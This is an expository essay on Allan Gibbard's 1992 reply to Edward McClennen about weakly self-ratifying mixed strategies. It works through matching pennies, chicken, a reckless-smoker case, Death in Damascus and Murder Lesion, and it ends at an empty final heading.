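# Gibbard's weakly self-ratifying strategies and McClennen's resolute choice

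## What Gibbard was replying to, and what "weakly self-ratifying" means

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In many simple games, game theorists advise each player to choose a move at random, with an exact probability for each one. But once you expect your opponent to follow this advice, other ways of playing look just as good to you, so it is hard to say why you should follow it yourself.

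*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard, 1992) is a nine-page discussion of this oddity. In it, Allan Gibbard, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, comments on *The Theory of Rationality for Ideal Games* by the philosopher Edward McClennen. McClennen's article comes just before the comments in *Philosophical Studies* (volume 65, pages 193 to 215). He had presented an earlier version at a workshop in Castiglioncello, Italy, in June 1989, and the workshop papers were published as *Knowledge, belief, and strategic interaction*, edited by Bicchieri and Dalla Chiara (1992). McClennen meanwhile revised his paper extensively and based a talk on it at the Pacific meeting of the American Philosophical Association in March 1991. Gibbard's comments, which reached the journal that August, are on the revised version.

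Gibbard never mentions resolute choice, McClennen's proposal that a rational agent can carry out an earlier plan even where a fresh choice would favour departing from it. He doesn't discuss plans or precommitment either. Resolute choice is probably the idea McClennen is best known for, and his major book on choice over time, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), had appeared only two years before. McClennen's list of references includes that book and a 1985 paper on resolute choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but Gibbard takes up neither.

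### McClennen on ideal games

An "ideal" game is one in which the players are rational and know all there is to know about each other's situation. The published summary of the earlier version, McClennen's *Rational choice in the context of ideal games*, lists the assumptions that theorists usually make about such games:

- Common knowledge. Both players are rational, both know the available strategies and each other's preferences, and if you know something relevant, the other player knows that you know it.
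- Utility maximization. You can put numbers on how much each player wants each outcome, and players rank gambles by expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up.
- Consequentialism. Players choose among strategies only by their preferences over the outcomes that go with them.

McClennen infers from common knowledge that there are no hidden arguments. If you have a conclusive reason to play one way, your opponent can find it too.

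An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows why that makes trouble. You have to cross a river, and there are three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance that a falling rock will crush you, and one carries a 20% chance of a cobra bite. You take the safe one. If the safe bridge is a day's hike away, you have to weigh the hike against the risk from the rocks, but the problem is still of the same type, because your plans don't affect what the rocks or the snakes do. Now suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank and will catch you if she waits at the bridge you choose. The safe bridge looks like a bad idea, since she'll expect you there. But then the bridge with the falling rocks looks like a bad idea too, since she can work out that you'd avoid the safe one. The same reasoning applies to the cobra bridge and then leads back to the safe one.

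Theorists call reasoning about the rocks and snakes parametric because you take the features of your situation as given and pick the best act. They call reasoning about the pursuer strategic. By Gibbard's account, McClennen thinks this difference is fundamental, and that games against nature (decisions whose outcome depends on facts about the world and not on another reasoner) call for a different kind of rationality from games against rational agents. Gibbard disagrees, though he shares the worry that led McClennen to this view.

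The worry concerns two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's equal loss. The standard solution, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to choose the minimax strategy, the one whose worst case is least bad. A strategy is a complete choice of how to act, either pure (one act for sure) or mixed (set probabilities for several acts, as when you let a coin decide). The minimax strategy is often mixed. According to Gibbard, McClennen accepts the minimax solution as correct but denies that expected-utility reasoning can support it.

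He had been saying something like this for a long time. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, credit him with noticing by 1976 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility do not imply their advice about zero-sum games. The axioms constrain how you rank gambles once you have probabilities, but they don't determine what probabilities to give your opponent's moves. If you are sure that she will take the cobra bridge, maximizing expected utility means taking one of the others, regardless of what minimax recommends.

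Hart and colleagues closed part of the gap by adding an axiom about how much control over the outcome is worth. They noted that this justifies valuing a game at its minimax value, but not yet playing the minimax strategy. More recently, Brandl and Brandt's *Justifying optimal play via consistency* called the search for foundations "surprisingly difficult". Their answer rests on axioms about coherent behaviour across different games. One requires that a strategy optimal in each of two games stay optimal when you don't know which of the two you are playing. McClennen therefore looks right on the narrow point, since people who want to derive minimax play keep having to add something to plain expected utility.

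Gibbard also opens his comments with a more specific problem about mixed strategies. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of the acts in it, weighted by their probabilities, so a mixture can't be better than the best of those acts. If the mixture is a best choice, every act that it gives you a chance of doing must be exactly as good as the mixture, and so must every other mixture of those acts. Yet game theorists recommend one particular mixture.

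### Jeffrey's test

Gibbard describes what sets the recommended mixture apart from equally good strategies using Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which Jeffrey introduced in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) briefly defines a ratifiable act as "one that is optimal if chosen".

The test has two steps. Suppose you learn that you are going to do A. Your own choice may be evidence about the world, so you first update your beliefs about everything outside your control. Then you hold those updated beliefs fixed and compare A with each alternative. In symbols, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

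U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A),

where U(B | A) is the expected utility of doing B, worked out with the probabilities you would have on learning that you will do A. Notice that B gets no probabilities of its own in this comparison. Both sides use the beliefs that go with A.

Jeffrey wanted the test for Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. If you learn that you are going to take only the opaque box, the million is very probably there, and given that it's there, you would get $1,000 more by taking both, so one-boxing fails the test. If you learn that you are going to take both, the opaque box is probably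 empty, and taking it alone would very likely get you nothing, so two-boxing passes.

The most direct reason to care whether a choice is ratifiable, given in Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), is that as soon as you commit yourself to an unratifiable option, you give yourself evidence that the commitment is irrational. Harper wanted people to choose only among their ratifiable options, where they have any, and he applied the test to mixed strategies as well as pure ones. He also thought that this answered a 1978 paper in which McClennen tried to show that game theory is inconsistent with its own foundations in decision theory. But Skyrms thought that someone who can see that no option is ratifiable may as well ignore the test and take whatever currently has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision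 Theory* describes it as an open problem what to do when no option passes, or several do.

Gibbard calls a strategy self-ratifying if, knowing that you were adopting it, you would rationally judge that it offered the best prospects. It is weakly self-ratifying if, with that same knowledge, you would judge that it tied for best with some other strategies. It is uniquely self-ratifying if no other strategy is self-ratifying.

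A self-ratifying strategy is weakly so if it ties with a rival when both are judged from its own standpoint, and uniquely so if no rival passes when judged from the rival's standpoint. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is uniquely but not weakly self-ratifying, since it wins outright. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards you for doing whatever he predicted, with a payoff of 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If those are your only two acts, each is self-ratifying without a tie, so neither is weakly or uniquely so. Gibbard is interested in strategies that are both weakly and uniquely self-ratifying: "Only one strategy recommends itself, but it recommends other strategies equally."

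### Matching pennies

The simplest game with this combination is matching pennies. You and an opponent each put down a penny at the same moment. If the sides match, you win 1 from her; if they don't, she wins 1 from you. Suppose she can foresee which strategy you adopt, including the probabilities in a mixed one, but not how a coin will land if you toss it to decide.

Say you decide to play heads with probability 0.6. She foresees this and plays tails, because tails gives her the better chance of a mismatch. Your strategy is now worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2. But if she is playing tails, you could win 1 for certain by playing tails yourself. So on learning that you were going to play 0.6, you would wish that you were playing something else. The same thing happens at any probability except one half:

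| Your probability of heads | Her reply, if she foresees it | What your strategy is worth | What you would do better to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | −1 | tails, worth +1 |
| 0.6 | tails | −0.2 | tails, worth +1 |
| 0.5 | anything is equally good for her | 0 | nothing, if she is also at 0.5 |
| 0.3 | heads | −0.4 | heads, worth +1 |

A small formula covers every row. If you play heads with probability p and she plays heads with probability q, your expected winnings are

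(2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

If p is 0.5, the result is 0 whatever she does, which is the minimax guarantee. The result is also 0 whatever you do if q is 0.5, and this creates the tie. When you both play 0.5, each of you is playing a best response, meaning a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy, but neither is the only best response. Gibbard calls this a neutral equilibrium, and it is the game's only equilibrium.

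The tie depends on what you believe about her. If you thought she would play heads with probability 0.55, heads for sure would be worth 0.1 to you and the even mixture would still be worth 0, so the mixture would not be self-ratifying, even weakly. Learning that you will play 0.5 doesn't by itself tell you that she will play 0.5, because against your 0.5 she has no reason to prefer one reply to another. In standard game theory, that belief comes from the assumption that she follows the theory too, but she faces the same tie as you do.

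The even mixture also needs a coin that she can't predict. Skyrms illustrates this with a "mean demon" who tries to hurt you by predicting your act. You lose 50 if he predicts the first act correctly, 100 if he predicts the second correctly, and nothing if he is wrong. If you can only choose one of the two pure acts, neither is ratifiable. If you also have a free and unpredictable randomizer, it is ratifiable to do the first act with probability 2/3 (your expected loss is then about 33 whichever act he bets on). But randomizing might be expensive, or the demon might predict the randomizer's result. Skyrms concludes that we can't assume a ratifiable option exists.

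Even with a perfect coin, it's unclear what reason you have to use it. If you are convinced that she is playing 0.5, every strategy gives you an expected payoff of 0. Playing 0.5 guarantees that expected payoff whatever she does, but this only protects you against a risk you don't think you are running.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a formal model of how two players could arrive at 0.5 without either having a reason to prefer it. The players are computer programs that can query an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that query the oracle themselves. Each program queries the oracle about which of its two acts has the higher expected utility, then does what the oracle answers. If the acts tie, the oracle may answer at random. In matching pennies, the random answers must have probability 0.5 for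 each player, because with any other probability the oracle would give at least one player a wrong answer. Each program on its own is indifferent between its acts, so the 0.5 comes from the requirement that the answers to both players be correct together.

That may be a good explanation of why an onlooker should expect 0.5, but it doesn't give the player a reason to choose it. If you have settled on tossing the coin and are sure that your opponent is tossing hers, you expect to lose nothing by putting the penny down heads up at the last second instead. If you had known in advance that you would do that, you would have expected her to know it too, and you would have wanted to play tails. But when you expect her to toss, heads is as good as the toss, and so is every other mixture. Why, then, choose the toss? McClennen and Gibbard both found this strange, and Gibbard warned early in his comments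 that he wasn't going to resolve it.

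## Chicken, a prize question and two robots: reasoning about a player who can predict you

In matching pennies, lopsided strategies fail because your opponent can foresee them. McClennen doubted that players are entitled to reason this way. He questioned an assumption that Gibbard calls Mutual Predictability. Under this assumption, you are convinced throughout your reasoning that by the time you work out what is rational, your opponent will already have foreseen your conclusion and will expect you to act on it.

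Gibbard explains why someone might assume so much. Suppose you think there is a fully convincing theory of how to play the game, but you haven't yet worked out what it recommends. You expect to follow it once you have. You also expect your opponent, who knows that you are rational, to work out the same theory and see what you will do. So you don't know what she will predict, but you are confident that she will be right.

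According to Gibbard, McClennen argued that anyone who accepts this assumption must also accept a ridiculous rule. The rule is to rate each strategy by how well things would go if your opponent correctly foresaw you adopting it, then pick the highest-rated one. This makes sense if you move first and she sees your move before she replies. In a simultaneous game she can't see it, and McClennen concluded that the assumption must be untenable. Gibbard agrees that the rule is ridiculous but denies that it follows from the assumption.

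### Chicken

Gibbard shows what is wrong with the rule using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. He gives no payoffs, but these will do:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
| You go straight | 1 | −10 |

The other driver faces the same payoffs. If he goes straight with probability q, going straight is worth 1 − 11q to you and swerving is worth −q. These are equal when q is 0.1. Going straight is better for you when q is lower than that, and swerving is better when it is higher.

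If he foresaw you swerving, he would go straight and you would get −1, but if he foresaw you going straight, he would swerve and you would get 1. Mixing doesn't improve on that, so under the rule you go straight. By the same rule he goes straight too, and you crash.

### "If I am going to" and "if I were to"

Gibbard thinks McClennen's argument conflates two claims. One is an epistemic conditional, about what to believe on learning that you will do something: "If I am going to do A, then he expects A." The other is a subjunctive conditional, about what would be so if you did it: "If I were to do A, he would expect A." Mutual Predictability supports only the first. You don't yet know whether A is the rational choice. If the rational choice is B, then he expects B, and he would be surprised if you did A.

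He illustrates the difference with a prize question. You are slow at arithmetic but always get the right answer in the end. You have won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and you can collect the money only if you correctly mark the total on a multiple-choice test with the options $110, $115, $120, $125 and $130. Since you are reliable, you can accept that if you are going to conclude that the answer is $130, you will get $130, and likewise for $125. You would rather have $130 than $125, but that is no reason to mark $130, because the sum is $125 and any other answer would get you nothing.

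Before you do the addition, you might consider the five answers equally likely to be right. Marking $130 would then be worth a fifth of $130, or $26. You would value it at the full $130 only if you confused the two conditionals.

Gibbard credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with discovering that subjunctive conditionals have a special role in decisions. If something bad would happen if you did an act, that counts against doing it, and if something good would happen, that counts in its favour. Stalnaker made the proposal in a letter to David Lewis in May 1972, and Gibbard and Harper argued for it in a 1978 paper. McClennen co-edited the collection in which their paper appeared and contributed a paper on minimax and expected utility. Gibbard finds Stalnaker's point "even fairly obvious", though he admits it has been controversial.

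### Two requirements on a rational strategy

With this distinction, Gibbard separates two requirements that look almost the same. Write r(X) for your opponent's best reply to X, and V(X, r(X)) for what X earns you against that reply. The standard requirement on a rational strategy X is that, for every alternative Y,

V(X, r(X)) ≥ V(Y, r(X)).

What Gibbard calls the silly requirement is that, for every alternative Y,

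V(X, r(X)) ≥ V(Y, r(Y)).

In the standard version, your opponent's reply stays fixed while you consider switching. In the silly version, she gets to reply again to each alternative. Here are both applied to chicken:

| Your strategy | His best reply | What you get | The most you could get against that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | go straight | −1 | −1 |
| Go straight | swerve | 1 | 1 |
| Go straight with probability 0.5 | swerve | 0.5 | 1, by going straight |
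| Go straight with probability 0.1 | anything; suppose he also goes straight with probability 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1, whatever you do |

We can apply the standard requirement by comparing the last two numbers in each row. Swerving and going straight both pass, and so does going straight with probability 0.1 if the other driver does the same. We can apply the silly requirement by finding the highest number in the "What you get" column, which belongs to going straight.

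McClennen's argument involves what he called the Maxilor Condition. Gibbard reads it as the standard requirement that your strategy be a best response to your opponent's best response to it, which he finds plausible. On this reading, McClennen's condition is sound, but the rule he drew from it doesn't follow.

Game theorists need only the epistemic conditional, which they use to rule out strategies. If heads were the rational choice in matching pennies, your opponent would expect it and play tails, and then heads would be a mistake. This argument does not depend on what she would do if you played heads irrationally.

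The standard requirement has the same form as Jeffrey's test, U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A). The silly one corresponds to U(A | A) ≥ U(B | B), which evaluates each act using the beliefs that go with choosing it. In Newcomb's problem that comparison favours taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million. Many philosophers think this choice is correct, so they would need an argument before giving the comparison up. Chicken supports Gibbard better because two people apply the rule to each other, and they can't both be right about what the other will do.

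The standard requirement doesn't tell the drivers which of the three strategies to use. If they are in exactly the same position and the correct theory gives both the same single recommendation, only 0.1 is left, because two drivers who both foresaw "go straight" would both want to swerve. They then crash one time in a hundred, and each has the familiar problem that every other strategy looks equally good. Without that symmetry, it may be hard to shorten the list. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that any method of solving games that meets certain conditions, including coherence across different games, has to accept all of a game's Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which both use 0.1.

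It is easy to mistake the silly requirement for the standard one. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, argues that players can't in general know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will turn out correct. In the proof, a player who knows both things about her opponent has to choose the strategy that does best against the opponent's best reply to it. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. By this reasoning, each goes to their own favourite place, expecting the other to have foreseen it, and they miss each other. Ismail concludes that the assumptions are inconsistent. But if Gibbard is right, we should reject the reasoning instead, because knowing that your opponent will turn out to be correct doesn't tell you that she would have been correct whatever you did.

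Sometimes the subjunctive conditional is true, though. Gibbard says you could reasonably go straight if you were reasonably convinced that, if you did, the other driver would expect it and so swerve. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) models players who think that others may detect a change of strategy and change their own in response. Suppose you expect the other driver to go straight, but think that if you switched from swerving to going straight, he would notice and swerve in time with probability d. Switching is then worth 11d − 10, which beats the −1 you get by swerving only if d is above 9/11, or about 82%. So the rule that McClennen ridiculed can give good advice, but only to people whose opponents really can see what they are about to do.

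### Minimax without moving first

Ismail finds no contradiction in two-player zero-sum games. In these games, your opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts you most, so the minimax strategy is the one that does best when your opponent makes their best reply to it. In matching pennies, the silly requirement therefore picks out the even mixture and breaks the tie. Unfortunately, this assumes that your opponent would adjust to whatever you chose.

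Von Neumann and Morgenstern used an argument of this kind. Brandl and Brandt quote Bacharach, who in 1987 called it "unworthy of them". In this argument, you choose as though you were playing a different game, in which you go first and your opponent sees your choice. Bacharach found no convincing reason to suppose that you are playing that game.

If you can't use that argument and the axioms of expected utility don't imply minimax, you need another premise, such as the axiom about control that Hart and colleagues added. Picture a game as a table of your payoffs, with your acts as rows and your opponent's acts as columns. If someone replaces two columns with their average, your opponent's choice between them no longer matters. She has lost some control, so by the axiom you are at least as well off as before. If someone averages two of your rows, you have lost some control, and you are no better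 off.

In matching pennies, this is enough to determine what the game is worth to you. Your payoffs are 1 and −1 in the heads row, and −1 and 1 in the tails row. Averaging the two columns turns every payoff into 0. This can't make you worse off, so the original game is worth at most 0. Averaging the two rows also turns every payoff into 0, but this can't make you better off, so the original game is worth at least 0. It is therefore worth exactly 0, which is its minimax value.

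An ordinary expected-utility maximizer might well reject the axiom. If you were sure your opponent would play heads, you would value the game at 1, and averaging the columns would reduce that value to 0. Hart and colleagues describe their axiom as combining extreme aversion to uncertainty about the columns with extreme attraction to uncertainty about the rows. You treat your opponent's act as completely controlled by someone who wants you to lose. So they fill McClennen's gap by changing the theory of preference, and even then you can agree that matching pennies is worth 0 and still play heads.

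### Two robots

Gibbard returns to the tie at the end of his comments and tentatively offers two suggestions. One is that these cases may have no ideally rational choice.

Gibbard's example is ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players clap twice and jump, landing first on two feet and then on one. One girl tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, that follow fixed programs and can read each other's program. Amma wants a match and Akua doesn't. If each could predict the other's foot in time, Amma would match Akua's and Akua would avoid Amma's. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them can't reason well enough to predict the other, even though it can read the other's program. A more powerful program could predict both. Gibbard concludes that for every possible algorithm there is a more powerful one,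 so there can't be an ideally powerful algorithm, just as there can't be a largest number.

He took the argument from Lewis and Richardson's 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. Michael Scriven had claimed that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, because a person who wants to avoid prediction can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson replied that this requires both people to finish their calculations. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor finishes, but a predictor who doesn't finish has to guess. So for any predictor there can be someone who escapes him, but it doesn't follow that there is someone who escapes every predictor.

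This argument covers only players who can't randomize, because someone with a truly random coin doesn't have to out-calculate anybody. Gibbard concedes that true randomization seemed to rescue ideal rationality, and wonders whether the tie shows that this was "too good to be true". That seems doubtful for matching pennies, where a fair coin already protects you against any opponent, so more reasoning power wouldn't help you.

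### Dick and Jane

Gibbard's other suggestion is more promising for games. Your situation and your rationality may not settle what you will do, because the correct theory might endorse several choices as equally rational. Your opponent could then know the theory and know that you are rational, but still not know which choice you will make, or even how probable each one is. Gibbard credits McClennen with the reasons for doubting that rationality fixes a single strategy. Giving up the assumption that it does also removes the support for Mutual Predictability, since there may be no single conclusion to foresee.

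Gibbard imagines Dick and Jane playing a zero-sum game with an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Neither of them has to randomize. Jane might be the type who does A for sure or the type who does B for sure, and Dick doesn't know which. The equilibrium probabilities matter as beliefs, because the equilibrium requires only that each player assign the right probabilities to the other's acts. In matching pennies, Jane can play heads for sure, as long as Dick thinks heads and tails equally likely. There is then no need to explain why she must choose one particular mixture of two acts that she finds equally good.

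Gibbard says he doesn't know how to work this out in a fully satisfactory way. Game theorists were already working it out. His comments reached *Philosophical Studies* in August 1991, and *Econometrica* received the first version of Aumann and Brandenburger's "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (1995) the next month. They too treat a mixed strategy as other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. They prove that if each of two players knows the game, that the other is rational, and what probabilities the other assigns, those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

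Matching pennies illustrates the proof. Suppose Dick wins when the pennies match, and he thinks that Jane will play heads with probability 0.6. Being rational, he plays heads. Jane knows what he thinks and that he is rational, so she is certain that he will play heads, and she plays tails. But Dick knows that she is certain of this and that she is rational, so he can't believe that she will probably play heads. The same reasoning rules out any belief, his or hers, that favours one side, so each must assign a probability of 0.5 to the other playing heads.

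This derivation supplies something missing from Gibbard's sketch, but it assumes that Dick and Jane know each other's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics about customers, though they add that they don't want to make too much of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces the belief reading to several earlier sources, none of which Gibbard cites. One is a 1973 theorem by John Harsanyi, in which each player's payoffs vary slightly with a private mood. Jane's mood, which Dick can't see, gives her a reason to prefer heads or tails. As the variations shrink towards zero, equilibria in which nobody randomizes approach the mixed equilibrium of the original game. That would explain how there could be two types of Jane.

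The belief reading also makes equilibrium less useful as a prediction. The encyclopedia describes a game in which Ann and Bob each get 2 if they both choose the high option, 1 if they both choose the low one, and nothing otherwise. If each thinks the other will choose high with probability 1/3, their beliefs are in equilibrium and each finds the two options equally good. Ann may then choose high while Bob chooses low, and they get nothing. Aumann and Brandenburger accept that they are describing players rather than advising them: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." They leave you free to do anything with your penny that is optimal given your beliefs.

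A more recent result needs less knowledge than theirs. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, start from a set of plausible acts for each player. All of a player's plausible acts must be best responses to a single belief about the opponent, and they must stay plausible when you discard implausible acts. Suppose that heads were the only plausible act for Dick, and tails the only one for Jane. If you discard heads for Jane, Dick is certain to face tails, so heads is a mistake for him and is no longer plausible. In zero-sum games, these conditions generally lead to the acts that have some chance of being played in equilibrium, which in matching pennies are heads and tails for both players. This fits well with Gibbard's suggestion that Jane may rationally do either.

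Later work in this tradition also supports Gibbard against McClennen on whether games need their own kind of rationality. The encyclopedia quotes Stalnaker's 1996 view that they don't, because other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, and you form beliefs about them as you do about natural disasters. But on the belief reading, the probabilities in a mixed strategy are another player's beliefs about you, so this reading can't explain a tie that arises when there is no other player.

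## The reckless smoker: the same puzzle with no opponent

Gibbard replies to the claim that games need their own kind of rationality with a case involving only one person. In this case, smoking causes cancer only in people who have a certain gene. The gene also makes people reckless in exactly this situation, so anyone who has it and enjoys smoking will smoke despite the danger. You know all this, and you would somewhat enjoy smoking but very much don't want cancer. Smoking would be evidence that you have the gene and that smoking will give you cancer, while refraining would be evidence that you don't have it and could have smoked safely.

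Gibbard admits that the story is far-fetched, but he only needs it to make a theoretical point. Nobody in it is trying to outguess you, yet settling on either act gives you evidence that the other would have been better, just as in matching pennies. He concludes that the important divide is between acts that are evidence about things they cannot affect and acts that are not, rather than between rational opponents and nature. Your choice of heads or tails is evidence about what your opponent expects, and your choice to smoke is evidence about your genes.

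Evidence of this kind doesn't cause the trouble by itself. Philosophers more often discuss a simpler case, the smoking lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Many versions make smoking itself harmless, as Sjölander (2026) notes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Smoking is then better by the same amount whether or not you have the lesion, so learning that you will smoke gives you no reason to stop. Smoking passes Jeffrey's test outright, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander's own version lets smoking cause cancer in some people. In Gibbard's story, an extreme case of this, the gene determines whether smoking is dangerous at all, and so which act is better.

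### One chance in four

Gibbard also lets you adopt a mixed strategy. Your probability of having the gene then rises continuously with the probability of smoking that you choose. He gives no numbers, so these are illustrative. Smoking itself is worth 1, cancer is worth −4, and refraining is worth 0. If you choose to smoke with probability p, your probability of having the gene is also p. The expected value of smoking is then 1 − 4p.

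| Chance you give yourself of smoking (p) | What smoking for sure looks worth | What refraining looks worth | What your own strategy looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

If p is 1, you must have the gene, so you would do better to refrain. If p is 0, you can't have it, so you would do better to smoke. Only p = 1/4 is self-ratifying, and only weakly, because once you adopt it every other strategy would do equally well. Gibbard's uniquely but weakly self-ratifying strategy therefore also appears in a game against nature.

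The tie occurs even if the gene's probability isn't exactly p, as long as that probability rises continuously from below 1/4 for people who are sure to refrain to above 1/4 for people who are sure to smoke. It must then equal 1/4 somewhere in between.

The highest number in the last column is at 1/8, not 1/4. People who give themselves one chance in eight of smoking do best on average, because few of them have the gene and some get to enjoy smoking. Choosing 1/8 for that reason would be the same mistake as going straight in chicken because the other driver would swerve if he foresaw it. You can't change your genes by choosing a smaller p. If you learned that you were going to adopt 1/8, you would value smoking for sure at 0.5 and want to do that instead.

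Gibbard finds this case harder than the games. Jane could play heads for sure, since her choice need not be evidence that Dick expected it. But the gene is correlated with your own strategy. If you settle on smoking for sure, the odds that you have the gene change, and your options are no longer tied.

The only way out Gibbard sees is that there may be no ideally rational thing to do. He suggests that however rational you are, you need to be more rational. A more rational being could work out what you are disposed to do, infer whether you have the gene and act accordingly, but you are "not guileful enough" to do this yourself.

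It isn't clear that more guile would help. The observer can treat your disposition as evidence about your genes because her own conclusion is not evidence about them. If you reached the same conclusion and changed your mind, your new choice would be evidence too. If the gene affected only your first inclination, your later choice would provide no further evidence, but then you could notice the inclination and choose accordingly, without much guile.

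### Death in Damascus

Gibbard had written about unstable choices before, in a 1978 paper with Harper that includes an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment was always in Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and that the man will die only if he is in the city listed in the book. If he is going to stay in Damascus, the book probably lists Damascus, so he would do better in Aleppo, and the reverse is true if he is going to Aleppo.

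Neither choice is ratifiable. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes Gibbard and Harper as writing that "the strangeness lies in the cases" and not in causal decision theory. Causal decision theory holds that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, given your present beliefs about what you can't affect. In 1992 Gibbard was less comfortable and wondered whether such cases have a rational solution at all.

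Harper argued that the man can toss a fair coin. If Death can't foresee how it lands, the even mixture passes Jeffrey's test. Meacham objects that this changes the problem, because the man now has infinitely many options instead of two, and a 50% chance of living instead of almost none. A coin would help him, but so would omniscience, and we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to ignorant people because omniscient people would be fine. Meacham objects in the same way to excusing a theory because the people who fare badly by following it couldn't bind themselves.

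Paul Weirich made a related point in 1985 with a version in which Death would know if the man randomized and find him wherever he was. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, agrees that we should be careful about solving a problem by adding options to it.

Meacham seems right about this, but his objection does not damage Gibbard's argument against McClennen. Gibbard includes mixed strategies in his story from the start, and he needs only one game against nature with the same structure as matching pennies. The objection does limit how we can use the answer of 1/4, because a smoker who can't randomize, like the man in Damascus, has no self-ratifying option.

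Even a smoker who can randomize depends on the gene being correlated, as in Gibbard's story, with the chance you give yourself of smoking and not with whether you end up smoking. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, shows why this matters. Suppose everyone who ends up smoking has the gene and nobody else does, even when a coin decides. If you adopt p = 1/4, the probability that you have the gene is still 1/4, and smoking for sure and refraining for sure each still look worth 0. But your mixture is now worth −0.75, because it gives you a 1/4 chance of smoking with the gene, which is worth −3, and a 3/4 chance of refraining, which is worth 0. You would therefore rather do either act for sure, so no strategy ratifies itself.

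Gibbard's version is more natural if you decide by tossing a coin, because it's hard to see how the result could correlate with your genes. Plommer's version fits the Death case better if Death foresees where you will actually be.

### Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan published several counterexamples to causal decision theory. James Joyce says in his 2012 article "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" that one of them, Murder Lesion, differs little from Gibbard's smoking example. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival, Alfred. If she hits him, things will go very well for her, and if she misses, they will go very badly. She is a trained shot and doesn't expect to shoot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

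Since Mary thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion, shooting seems rational for her under causal decision theory. But Egan and the people he asked thought it was clearly irrational.

In Joyce's version, 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot, and 10% of everyone else shoots. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining is worth 0. (Divide these payoffs by ten and you have the smoker's, which were −3, 1 and 0.) On Mary's initial beliefs, shooting is worth

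0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Out of every 100 people, 16 shoot with the lesion and 8 shoot without it. So if Mary learned that she was going to shoot, she would think it 2/3 likely that she had the lesion, and she would value shooting at about −16.7. Of the 76 who refrain, 4 have the lesion, so if she learned that she was going to refrain, she would value shooting at about 7.9.

Joyce argues that Mary shouldn't act on her initial beliefs, because they leave out evidence readily available to her. Going by the statistics, she gives herself a 24% chance of shooting. But shooting looks better to her, and if she thinks she is rational, she should expect to do what looks better. That expectation is evidence about the lesion. Suppose she raises her estimate that she will shoot to 50%. The probability of the lesion then rises to about 36%, and shooting is worth about −4.4, so she should expect to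 refrain instead. Under plausible assumptions, these corrections settle where Mary gives the lesion a probability of 25% and shooting a probability of about 32%, and both acts are worth 0.

At that point, Joyce permits her to shoot, refrain or use any mixture of the two. Neither pure act is ratifiable, but he thinks that doesn't matter. So his answer to Gibbard's question about ideal rationality is that there is an ideally rational way to think about the choice, and it leaves her free to do either.

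Plommer tentatively accepts most of this, but not that Mary may use a mixture. Joyce's statistics connect the lesion with shooting itself, so by Plommer's method, giving herself a 0.32 chance of shooting is worth about −5.4. Mary should then prefer either pure act to the mixture.

### Is it irrational to shoot?

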